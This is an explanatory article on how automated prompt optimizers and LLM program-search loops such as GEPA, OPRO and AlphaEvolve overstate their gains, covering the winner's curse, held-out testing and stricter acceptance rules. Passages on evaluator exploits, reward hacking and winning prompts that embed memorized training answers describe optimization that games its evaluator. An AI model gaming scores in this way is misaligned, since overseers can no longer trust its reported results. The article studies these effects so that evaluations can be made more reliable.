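# Metric Overfitting in Automated Prompt Optimization and Evaluator-Driven Program Search

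## What is an evaluator-driven search loop, and how can its score mislead?

In an evaluator-driven search loop, a language model proposes versions of something and an automatic evaluator scores them. The model bases its next proposals on the versions with the best scores, and the cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times. Engineers and mathematicians use such loops to find better prompts (the written instructions that steer a language model), faster code, and mathematical objects that beat a known record. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same throughout. At the end, the loop returns the best-scoring version and its score. People tend to quote that score, but it often overstates how good the version is.

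Each proposal is a *candidate*. The *evaluator* is everything that turns a candidate into a score. It can be a few lines of code, a set of questions with known answers, or a second language model that acts as a *judge*. Many evaluators include a *verifier*, which checks whether a candidate is valid. The search is called *prompt optimization* when the candidates are instructions for a fixed model and *program search* when they are pieces of code.

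### One round of the loop

Each round of the loop proposes candidates, scores them, and selects among them before proposing more. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this process to the prompts of a question-answering system. The system searches for documents with the user's question, summarizes what it finds, and then has a language model write a second search query for whatever is still missing. The starting prompt for that second query was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

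GEPA, a prompt optimizer, runs the system with the current prompt on a small batch of training questions and records each attempt: the query, the model's reasoning, the score and any written feedback from the evaluator. A language model then receives the prompt and this record and writes a new version. GEPA reruns the batch with the new version. If the average score goes up, the new prompt joins a pool of candidates and GEPA scores it on a separate set of questions. GEPA then draws a candidate from the pool and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

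By the end of the search, the one-line prompt had grown to about a page. It now included a warning against paraphrasing the original question and advice to look for a broader or connected topic that the first documents only hint at. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the query should name the region. After GEPA rewrote the prompts, the system's score with GPT-4.1 Mini on questions not used in the search rose from 38.0 to 69.0 out of 100.

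*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies program search to the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a closed circuit of four links. The traditional method starts from a random network and adds or removes one link at a time, keeping changes that improve the count. Program search instead changes short Python programs that build networks. A language model writes several variants of a simple program. The evaluator runs each one, counts the links in the resulting network, and subtracts a penalty for triangles and four-link circuits. The model then bases the next variants on the better-scoring programs.

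Searching over programs instead of networks can help because the best network for this puzzle, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description as code, while many of the mediocre networks that trap the traditional method may have none. In most of their own experiments, Georgiev and colleagues went further and made each candidate a search routine. The routine runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds.

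### The main systems

Both kinds of loop took shape in 2023. For prompts, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). At each step, the model received a few sample questions and a list of earlier prompts, sorted from worst to best by their accuracy on a small training set, and wrote up to eight new prompts. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, the best prompt it found was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." This prompt reached 80.2% on the test questions, compared with 71.8% for the hand-written "Let's think step by step" and only 58.8% for another hand-written prompt that also asked for step-by-step work. Small changes in wording can affect the score this much, so a search can find better prompts. OPRO is now part of the field's history, and its experiments used PaLM 2 and the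 GPT models of 2023.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives the model not only a score but also the evaluator's written output, such as a compiler's error message or the checklist items that an answer failed. It can also build on prompts other than the single best one. A prompt with the top score on at least one validation question stays available unless another prompt clearly dominates it, and prompts that lead on more questions are chosen more often.

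FunSearch is the ancestor of today's evaluator-driven program search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it pairs a pretrained language model with a systematic evaluator. FunSearch evolved one Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now labels it "legacy".

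AlphaEvolve is its successor at Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to whole files of code, hundreds of lines long and in any programming language, using thousands of model samples instead of millions. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Strassen's 1969 algorithm. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), by May 2026 the company was regularly using the system to help design its next generation of AI chips and was offering it to commercial customers, including the payments firm Klarna.

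OpenEvolve is a later open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* describes four parts that mirror the original's: a sampler that assembles prompts, a group of language models, a pool of evaluators and a database of scored programs. The main example on OpenEvolve's package page is a packing of 26 circles, which went from random placement to the level of published results in 460 generations. Researchers have begun to use OpenEvolve as a baseline. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a newer open-source system beat both OpenEvolve and the similar ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets, but the new system's developers ran that comparison.

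### What reaches the model, and where the pressure comes from

This kind of loop includes the scores of earlier programs in the model's prompt. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version of the program with its accuracy, 0.796, then the current version with 0.862, and then a request for a new idea, written as a code edit. The model's reply adds layers to the network and changes the training method, with a short explanation of why this should help. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the new program with its results. Users can also add background, such as equations or research papers.

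Selection is the other half of the loop. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project to speed up calculations on encrypted data, only top-ranked programs that also worked correctly went back into the database. A filter like this raises scores even if the model has no information about what the evaluator measures, because programs that score well for any reason survive and the next proposals resemble them.

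The pressure on the metric comes through two channels, and there is some evidence on each. When Novikov and colleagues removed both at once by giving the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on the two problems they tried. Agrawal and colleagues tested selection alone by changing only GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to build on. Across four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, always picking the current best prompt gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, keeping the best four gained 5.11, and GEPA's own rule gained 12.44.

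Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite plane that must satisfy a condition about lines. In a plane of q² points, the search without hints found only sets that left out some multiple of q log q points. The team then added to the prompt that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. With the same evaluator, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out roughly that many.

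Context can also carry information about the evaluator. An error message or a failed checklist item helps the model fix a real fault and shows which faults the evaluator can detect.

### Training, validation and test sets

The standard defence against inflated scores in machine learning is to divide the available cases into three groups. The optimizer has full access to the questions and answers in the *training set* and uses them to generate new candidates. It compares candidates on the *validation set*, where it gets the scores but not the contents. The *test set* is used only after the search is over, to measure the winner. Agrawal and colleagues follow this scheme, and their figures of 38.0 and 69.0 are test scores.

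GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set, and it uses most of its evaluation budget to compute those scores. A validation score is therefore not an independent check on the chosen prompt, even though the model never sees the validation questions. A *held-in score* is a score on cases that the search used to generate or select candidates, which includes validation scores. A *held-out score* comes from cases that the search used for neither purpose. Only the test set provides one, and only until someone tries another candidate after reading the result.

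Comparing the two kinds of score is the usual way to detect *overfitting*, which means fitting the cases or distribution used in the search in ways that do not carry over to others. Some projects use only two groups of cases. Novikov and colleagues, for example, used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication code that Google runs when training its Gemini models. They collected the matrix shapes that real users needed, let AlphaEvolve optimize on half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the result worked more generally.

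### Three ways for the score to exceed the value

A held-out score is still a score, and the evaluator may be measuring the wrong thing. It helps to write down everything that separates the number at the end of a search from what the user wanted. Let S be the evaluator's score and V the real value of a candidate p, on the same scale. S_heldin is the score on the cases in the search. S_search is the expected score on fresh cases from the same source, or distribution. S_target is the expected score on the cases that the user cares about, and V_target is the real value on those cases. Then:

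S_heldin(p) − V_target(p) = [S_heldin(p) − S_search(p)] + [S_search(p) − S_target(p)] + [S_target(p) − V_target(p)]

The equation holds for any numbers because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket has a different cause. The first comes from luck and memorized cases, the second from a change of distribution, and the third from evaluator error.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses 50 messages from its spring inbox to tune a prompt for answering customer emails, and a language model judges whether each reply solves the customer's problem.

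| Quantity | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_heldin | Judge's pass rate on the 50 tuning e-mails | 90 |
| S_search | Judge's expected pass rate on other e-mails from the spring inbox | 84 |
| S_target | Judge's expected pass rate on next year's e-mails | 75 |
| V_target | Share of next year's customers whose problem the reply really solves | 60 |

The score overstates the value by 30 points. Six of those points come from luck and memorized cases, because the winning prompt happened to suit those 50 e-mails or contains the answers to a few of them. (A winner chosen for its high score has usually had some luck, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.) Nine points come from the change of distribution, since next year's customers ask about products that did not exist in spring. The other 15 come from evaluator error, because the judge passes replies that sound right but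 are wrong.

Each part of the gap needs its own check. Fresh spring e-mails would expose the six points, but only next year's e-mails would expose the nine. New e-mails can't expose the 15, however many there are, if the same judge marks them. A careful split into training, validation and test sets can therefore leave the largest part of the gap unchanged.

Any of the bracketed terms can also be negative. For example, a verifier that rejects correct answers makes a candidate look worse than it is. Errors of opposite sign can offset each other. The search can still have improved the prompt despite a gap of 30 points. If the company's old prompt scored 70 with the judge and had a real value of 50, the loop raised the judge's score by 20 points and the real value by 10.

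Google's data-centre scheduler is a real case with a check at each level. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better formula for ranking the machines that could take an incoming job, so that fewer machines would run out of memory while processors sat idle, or the reverse. During the search, a simulator scored each formula by replaying historical workloads. The team then tested the winning formula on a separate set of recent workloads, which checks for lucky scores and for at least some change over time. That test also ran in simulation, so it could not reveal a fault in the simulator. The team could measure the real effect only after Google had deployed the formula on all its machines. It recovered an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which they report confirmed the simulator's results.

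Most searches lack such a last step, and strong optimization does the most harm through evaluator error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The survey deals mainly with training, where the weights do change, but it centres on nearly the same quantity. It defines a "proxy gap" as an output's true reward minus the reward the evaluator gives it. Averaged over the target distribution and with the sign reversed, this gap is the evaluator error in the equation above. The survey's account of how the gap grows also fits search loops. At first, higher scores go with better quality. Under strong pressure, the optimizer moves toward unusual outputs for which the evaluator was never reliable.

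Designers sometimes choose an imperfect score on purpose. In a puzzle about how many cylinders can all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful because it gave partial credit for near misses. In other cases, designers do not yet know what they want to exclude. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering hidden constraints before they could guide the system toward valid solutions.

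An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores highly through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the intended task. Georgiev and colleagues found enough of these to speak of a "cheating phenomenon". The pattern is older than language models. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, and in many of them a system satisfied its objective as written but not as intended. They also trace celebrated successes, such as the unexpected move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, to the same process. An optimizer searches for high scores in the same way whether it finds an exploit or a real solution.

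How much each bracket matters depends on what the search is for. The 50-point network is a single case, and its evaluator gives the same count every time, so luck and change of distribution don't matter. The score can mislead only if the verifier checks the wrong property. Agrawal and colleagues also don't need to generalize when they use GEPA to write fast code for a fixed list of tasks, so they put the same tasks in the training and validation sets and let the search "overfit" them. A scheduling formula, by contrast, has to work on next month's jobs. A prompt for customer e-mails has to work on messages nobody has written yet, and a judge that can be wrong marks the results, so all three brackets apply.

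## Why does the best-scoring candidate usually look better than it is?

A candidate's score on a fixed set of cases depends partly on quality and partly on luck. A prompt that answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run may get 13 out of 16 right on one set and 9 on another. For a single prompt written before anyone looked at the questions, good and bad luck cancel on average. But a search loop scores many candidates and keeps the highest scorer, which favors candidates that were lucky. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its quality, an effect called the winner's curse, even if the evaluator measured every candidate fairly.

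The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace the same effect through research on management decisions, where it is called "post-decision surprise" or the "optimizer's curse", and treat it as a case of regression to the mean. They add that statistical corrections fix only the estimate. If the winner is a poor candidate, a corrected score shows this but does not provide a better one.

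### The size of the false gain

Suppose a search has k equally good candidates and scores each on n cases. Let σ be the standard deviation of a candidate's score on a single case. Averaging over n cases leaves a random error with standard deviation σ/√n. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score exceeds the true value on average by

false gain = (σ/√n) × κ_k

where κ_k is the expected largest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

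A simple upper bound on κ_k is √(2 ln k). If M is the largest of the k draws and t is any positive number, then e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)], because the exponential function is convex. The largest of k positive numbers is at most their sum, and each draw contributes e^(t²/2) on average, so E[e^(tM)] is at most k·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The bound is loose when k is small. For four candidates it is 1.67, while the true value is 1.03, and for 20 it is 2.45, while the true value is 1.87.

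If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, a right-or-wrong score on one question has σ = √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46. On 16 questions, each prompt's score has a standard error of about 11.5 points, so the best of the 20 should score 1.87 × 11.5, or about 21 points, too high. The search returns a prompt that scores about 91% but will get 70% in use. (An exact calculation gives 20 points, since no score can exceed 100%.) On 256 questions, the standard error is 2.9 points and the overestimate about 5.

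Scoring candidates on sixteen times as many questions cuts the false gain in the best score to a quarter. The false gain grows slowly as candidates are added. On 256 questions, going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises it from about 5 points to 9.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested for this effect in 11 open-weight models on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each model, a tuning program produced a shortlist of prompts, which the researchers scored on a separate pool of questions. They compared the top score with a reference, which they computed by repeatedly weighting the prompts on one half of the pool and scoring them on the other half. The top score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

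Luck probably explains only part of the difference. The reference gives the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weights (a prompt that is five points more accurate gets about 5% more weight), so the difference also includes any real advantage the winner had over the rest of its shortlist.

### Shared errors and shrinkage

The formula assumes independent errors, but candidates in a search usually face the same questions. If those questions are unusually easy, all the scores rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates matters. To estimate it, one can subtract one candidate's score from another's on every question and use half the variance of these differences as σ² in the formula.

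For two equally accurate prompts that disagree on a share d of the questions, σ² becomes d/2. Two independent prompts with 70% accuracy disagree on 42% of questions, so σ² is still 0.21. Rewrites of a single prompt may disagree on only 10%, which lowers σ² to 0.05. The best of 20 rewrites on 16 questions then has a false gain of about 10 points instead of 21.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and e that of the noise. If both are normal, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by a shrinkage factor:

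true lead ≈ measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has one of 4 points, the shrinkage factor is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. A candidate that measures 10 points above average is then probably about 2 points above it. Testing on four times as many cases would halve the noise to 2 points and raise the factor to 0.5, so the same 10-point lead would suggest a true lead of about 5 points. Shrinkage does not change the ranking when the noise is the same for every candidate, so the top scorer remains the best choice, though most of its lead may be luck.

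### The curse inside a running loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied this reasoning to loops in which a Qwen model rewrites its own instruction. A run starts from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model sees its current instruction (the *incumbent*), four questions it answered wrongly, and a task description, and it writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set, which stays the same in every generation, and replaces the incumbent if the best version scores higher. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. They tested the loops on TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types), and GSM8K (math problems), and measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 items.

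In some runs the researchers scored every candidate on those 600 items, including those the loop rejected. First rewrites often helped, at least on TREC, where 75 to 100% of them beat the one-line starting prompt. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task. A loop that accepts any higher-scoring candidate is therefore choosing among changes that mostly don't improve the prompt.

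The study's Proposition 1 gives the expected overstatement for one generation. It splits the error in a candidate's measured gain into a part that all candidates share, because they face the same incumbent and the same items, and a part specific to each candidate. With K candidates, a spread s in their true effects and candidate-specific noise e, the best one's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

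(1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × κ_K, where h = s²/(s² + e²)

plus the average of the shared error, which is zero on a fresh selection set. If all candidates are equally good, s is zero and the expression reduces to the simpler formula above. With a spread of 2 points, noise of 4 and four candidates, it gives 3.7 points.

A loop that accepts only positive gains overstates them by more than this when most changes are harmful. Suppose a candidate is really 4 points worse than the incumbent and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate passes only if noise adds more than 4 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 6.1 points, so the average logged gain is 2.1 points for a change that actually lowers performance by 4.

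To test the noise model, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the 600 items into a mock selection set and a remainder. They chose the best candidate of each generation on the mock set and compared its lead over the other candidates on the two parts. With 16 items in the mock set, the lead on the remainder was 1 to 51% of the lead on the mock set. The formula based on normal distributions predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064, and a version that used the actual spread of effects reduced the error to 0.034.

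The model's predictions matched less closely for ordinary loops, which choose candidates on their own small sets. First-generation candidates accepted using 16 items had their gains overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. But predictions for individual settings were off by several points. On Banking77, for example, the observed overstatement was 12.9 points and the predicted one was 7.0.

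The main evidence comes from runs whose hypotheses the researchers wrote down in advance, covering four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds each. *Inflation* is a program's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. After 20 generations of greedy acceptance, the final instruction's inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On TREC, the larger set also produced better instructions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised held-out accuracy by 24.2 points instead of 13.7. On GSM8K, the larger set made no reliable difference to held-out accuracy.

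### Lock-in

When an incumbent wins partly by luck, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. In the runs with 16 selection items, the incumbent's inflation relative to the starting instruction's grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. Versions accepted against an already selected incumbent overstated their own gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the model for a fresh set, as would be expected with lock-in.

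It is harder to tell whether lock-in blocks real progress. In the runs where the researchers scored every candidate, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. In those later generations, 16% of candidates still had a positive effect on the 600 held-out items, but nearly all of those effects were smaller than the measurement error of about 1.8 points. These candidates may be small improvements that the loop missed, or they may have no real effect.

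Lock-in may even help a loop. In one exploratory setting with three seeds, drawing a new selection set every generation doubled the number of accepted changes but lowered the final gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points, because the incumbent's inflated score no longer blocked harmful rewrites that scored well by luck.

### GEPA with 16, 64 and 256 validation items

Hu and Tang also ran GEPA five times per configuration, with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the new prompts. The table gives the averages after 1,000 metric calls, each of which scores one prompt on one question. The validation gain is the rise in validation score from the starting prompt to the returned one, and the real gain is the corresponding rise on the 600 held-out items. All values are in percentage points.

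| Task | Validation items | Validation gain | Real gain | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 | −4.5 | 0.2 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
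| GSM8K | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Inflation differs from the overstatement of the gain (the validation gain minus the real gain) because luck also affects the starting prompt's validation score. The negative inflation for TREC with 256 items means those validation sets were slightly harder than the held-out items.

*Regret* is the best held-out accuracy among a search's candidates minus the held-out accuracy of the one it returned. On TREC with 16 validation items, GEPA had found a prompt at least 4.9 points better than the one it returned. This is a lower bound because Hu and Tang scored only about a dozen prompts per run on the held-out items. That covers the whole candidate pool with 256 validation items but only a quarter of it with 16, so the regret figures can't be compared fairly across set sizes.

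Overstatement on the small validation set grew with more search. After 2,250 calls, GEPA's pool held 91 prompts when it used 16 validation items and nine when it used 256. By then, the 16-item set overstated the gain on TREC by 26.5 points, while the prediction from Proposition 1 was 14.1. On Banking77 it overstated the gain by 18.8 points, while the prediction was 12.6. Wherever GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction.

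The formula assumes that the pool is sampled independently of the validation set, but GEPA uses validation scores to choose which prompts to build on. Rewrites of a prompt that happens to suit those 16 items can keep part of that fit, so chance gains can add up over successive rewrites. Hu and Tang point to this selection within the pool but did not test it separately.

Using more validation items did not increase GEPA's real gain. A smaller set let GEPA test many more candidates on the same budget, which apparently made up for the poorer choice among them. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, allowed a cleaner comparison because it proposes a fixed list of instructions and then searches among them. With nearly identical lists, its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 points with 16.

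The risk of overestimating a candidate is highest when there is little left to gain. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompt, scores on 16 validation items rose by 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Stricter rules for accepting a candidate

If luck gets bad candidates accepted, a natural remedy is to demand stronger evidence before a change goes in. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with several stricter rules:

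- The *McNemar test* looks only at items where the candidate and the incumbent differ, and accepts if the candidate wins more of them than chance would explain at the 5% level.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the winner on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- A *Bayes gate* shrinks the measured gains with the help of a pilot run, which estimates how good and how varied proposals usually are, and accepts a candidate if its shrunken gain is still positive.
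- *PACE* (2026) treats each item on which the two differ as a bet. An imaginary stake grows by half when the candidate wins and halves when it loses, and the candidate goes in once the stake reaches 20 times its starting value.

The Bayes gate can set a very high threshold. If the average proposal loses 2 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate has to measure more than 8 points better than the incumbent before its expected gain is positive.

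PACE can stop as soon as it has enough evidence, without invalidating the test. Its guarantee limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate, not for the whole run, so false acceptances can still add up over many rounds. The guarantee also applies only to one fixed candidate tested on fresh items, and Hu and Tang note that choosing the best of several candidates before testing, and then reusing the items, voids it. With a 16-item set, PACE rarely accepts a candidate because it needs at least eight more wins than losses.

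On isolated decisions with fresh items, the cautious Bayes gate did better than greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the gate did 0.77 points better per decision where both were available. The gate accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance, but 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

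The advantage disappeared over complete runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, but neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, the McNemar test lost 7.4 points of real gain with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected almost every rewrite, including the early ones that were real improvements. The experiment could reliably detect a benefit from the Bayes gate only if it was at least about 3 points, so a smaller one may have gone unnoticed. Lock-in might also explain part of the result, since an incumbent with an inflated score already makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

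Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the search. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items the loop had never used removed the average bias in the gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget for scoring candidates. The remaining error is about as large as a typical gain.

### GEPA and SkillOpt on two models

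Readers can check a published validation gain against this arithmetic if the paper gives the number of cases, the number of candidates and the spread of the paired differences. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did so for GEPA and for SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. The study used two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and two benchmarks, HotpotQA (questions whose answers combine several documents) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The tests used 500 and 250 questions that the optimizers had not seen.

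GEPA, run with DeepSeek on HotpotQA, compared nine candidates on 100 validation questions, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.181. The standard error of an average gain is therefore 1.81 points. Multiplying by √(2 ln 9) = 2.10 gives the study's noise scale of 3.8 points. Multiplying instead by 1.485, the exact expected maximum of nine standard normal draws, gives 2.7 points.

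Giummarra and colleagues also simulated how much gain luck alone would produce. They shifted the paired differences to an average of zero, flipped their signs at random, kept the best of nine simulated candidates, and repeated this 20,000 times. The median best gain was 2.6 points, so the exact formula was close and the bound was about 40% too high. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, less than luck alone would typically produce.

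The table extends the comparison to all four DeepSeek runs, in percentage points. The "exact maximum" column replaces √(2 ln k) with κ_k.

| Run | Bound | Exact maximum | Simulated median | Simulated 95th percentile | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA (n = 100, k = 9) | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA (n = 100, k = 20) | 7.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
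| SkillOpt, MATH-500 (n = 50, k = 20) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 (n = 100, k = 3) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 exceeds the noise and clearly carried over to the test questions. Both the formula and the simulation treat the candidates as independent, although all share the starting prompt's error. In Hu and Tang's runs, the candidate-specific part was about half of the error variance. A similar share here would lower the exact figures by a quarter to a third. GEPA's gain on HotpotQA would still be below the average for luck, at about 2 points. SkillOpt's 6.0 points on MATH-500 would be somewhat above its average for luck, but not far enough to rule luck out.

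A gain that is larger than the noise may still be narrower than it looks. GEPA's prompt for MATH-500 changed 18 test answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously run out of space before giving a final answer, and in the other six it had given a correct answer in a form the scorer rejected. The study found no case in which the prompt corrected faulty mathematics.

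SkillOpt's harmful edit on HotpotQA added an instruction to include qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the expected answer was "8,211". The edit helped on a few selection questions but lowered the test score.

With Qwen, GEPA raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 82.8% to 90.4%, but on HotpotQA it returned the starting prompt unchanged. SkillOpt's score on the HotpotQA selection set rose by 15.6 points, yet its test score ended 3.2 points below the one-line prompt's. The study did not simulate luck for the Qwen runs, but 15.6 points is far above any gain in the DeepSeek simulations with the same number of questions and candidates. SkillOpt also started from a selection score of only 62%, while the one-line prompt scored 82% on the test. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of 100 questions. Each optimizer ran only once per model and benchmark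 in the main comparison, so these results can't show whether an outcome is typical of the optimizer or due to chance in a single search.

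## Do optimized prompts learn general rules or the examples they were tuned on?

A tuned prompt can do worse on new questions because of its content as well as luck in selection. A model that rewrites a prompt after reading failed attempts may add a rule that helps with every question of the same kind, or it may add only the answers to the questions it read.

Yang and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that training accuracy with their optimizer, OPRO, was often 5 to 20 percentage points above test accuracy. OPRO kept no validation set by default, and they saw no need for one because, in trial runs that included one, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. If overfitting inflates every prompt's training accuracy by about the same amount, the prompt with the highest training accuracy is still the right one to pick.

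That argument is about ranking, and it suited the prompts of the time. OPRO's best instructions for math problems were one sentence long, too short to hold a list of answers, and users could ask for instructions that were "concise and generally applicable". GEPA's prompts can be pages long, and the model that writes them often sees the correct answers, so it can copy those answers into the prompt.

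### A research agent tuned on 24 questions

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for memorization. Its agent answers a question with a short report that cites its sources. One model plans the report and delegates searches of a fixed collection of news documents to a second model. GEPA used GPT-5.5 to rewrite the standing instructions of both, and GPT-5.4 ran the agent.

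Each report received a score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer scored 0 regardless of its citations. For a correct answer, 30% of the score depended on whether the cited sources were relevant to the claim, 30% on whether they supported the specific facts, 25% on whether the links existed in the collection, and 15% on correct numbering. Smaller language models judged relevance, factual support and borderline answers.

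The researchers split the questions into 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, keeping all questions from the same source article in one set. An answer copied from a training question therefore could not help on the test.

GEPA wrote six new candidate prompts in 240 runs of the agent. The best one raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the 500 test tasks, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The improvement was real, but the validation gain was about 2.6 times as large as the test gain. Scores rose on 287 test tasks, fell on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Most of the large losses came from a new rule to state the answer first, which usually helped but sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

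Lumer and colleagues repeated the search twice with different random seeds. The held-out gains from the three runs were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112, all clearly above zero and averaging 0.107. The second gain lies outside the first run's interval because that interval covers only the choice of test tasks, not the randomness of the search. The validation gains, in the same order, were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, so the run with the smallest validation gain did better on new topics than the run with the middle one. OPRO's assumption that the ranking survives overfitting did not hold across these three runs.

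### The answer key in the winning prompt

The winning prompts contained long sections, with titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts", that listed training questions word for word with their answers and source addresses. These sections made up 52% of the planner's prompt and 39% of the researcher's, and the first accepted rewrite already had one. Across the candidates, the memorized share had a correlation of 0.83 with the validation score. GEPA was adding general rules in the same rewrites, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the gain came from memorization.

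To test whether the winning prompt had learned general rules or the training examples, the researchers scored it and the original prompt on the 24 training questions, where having answers in the prompt should help most. The gain was only 0.090, about the same as on unseen topics. They also wrote 96 new questions about the training articles, and the gain on those was 0.112. The gain was smaller for the article groups whose answers appeared in the prompt (0.071) than for the others (0.154).

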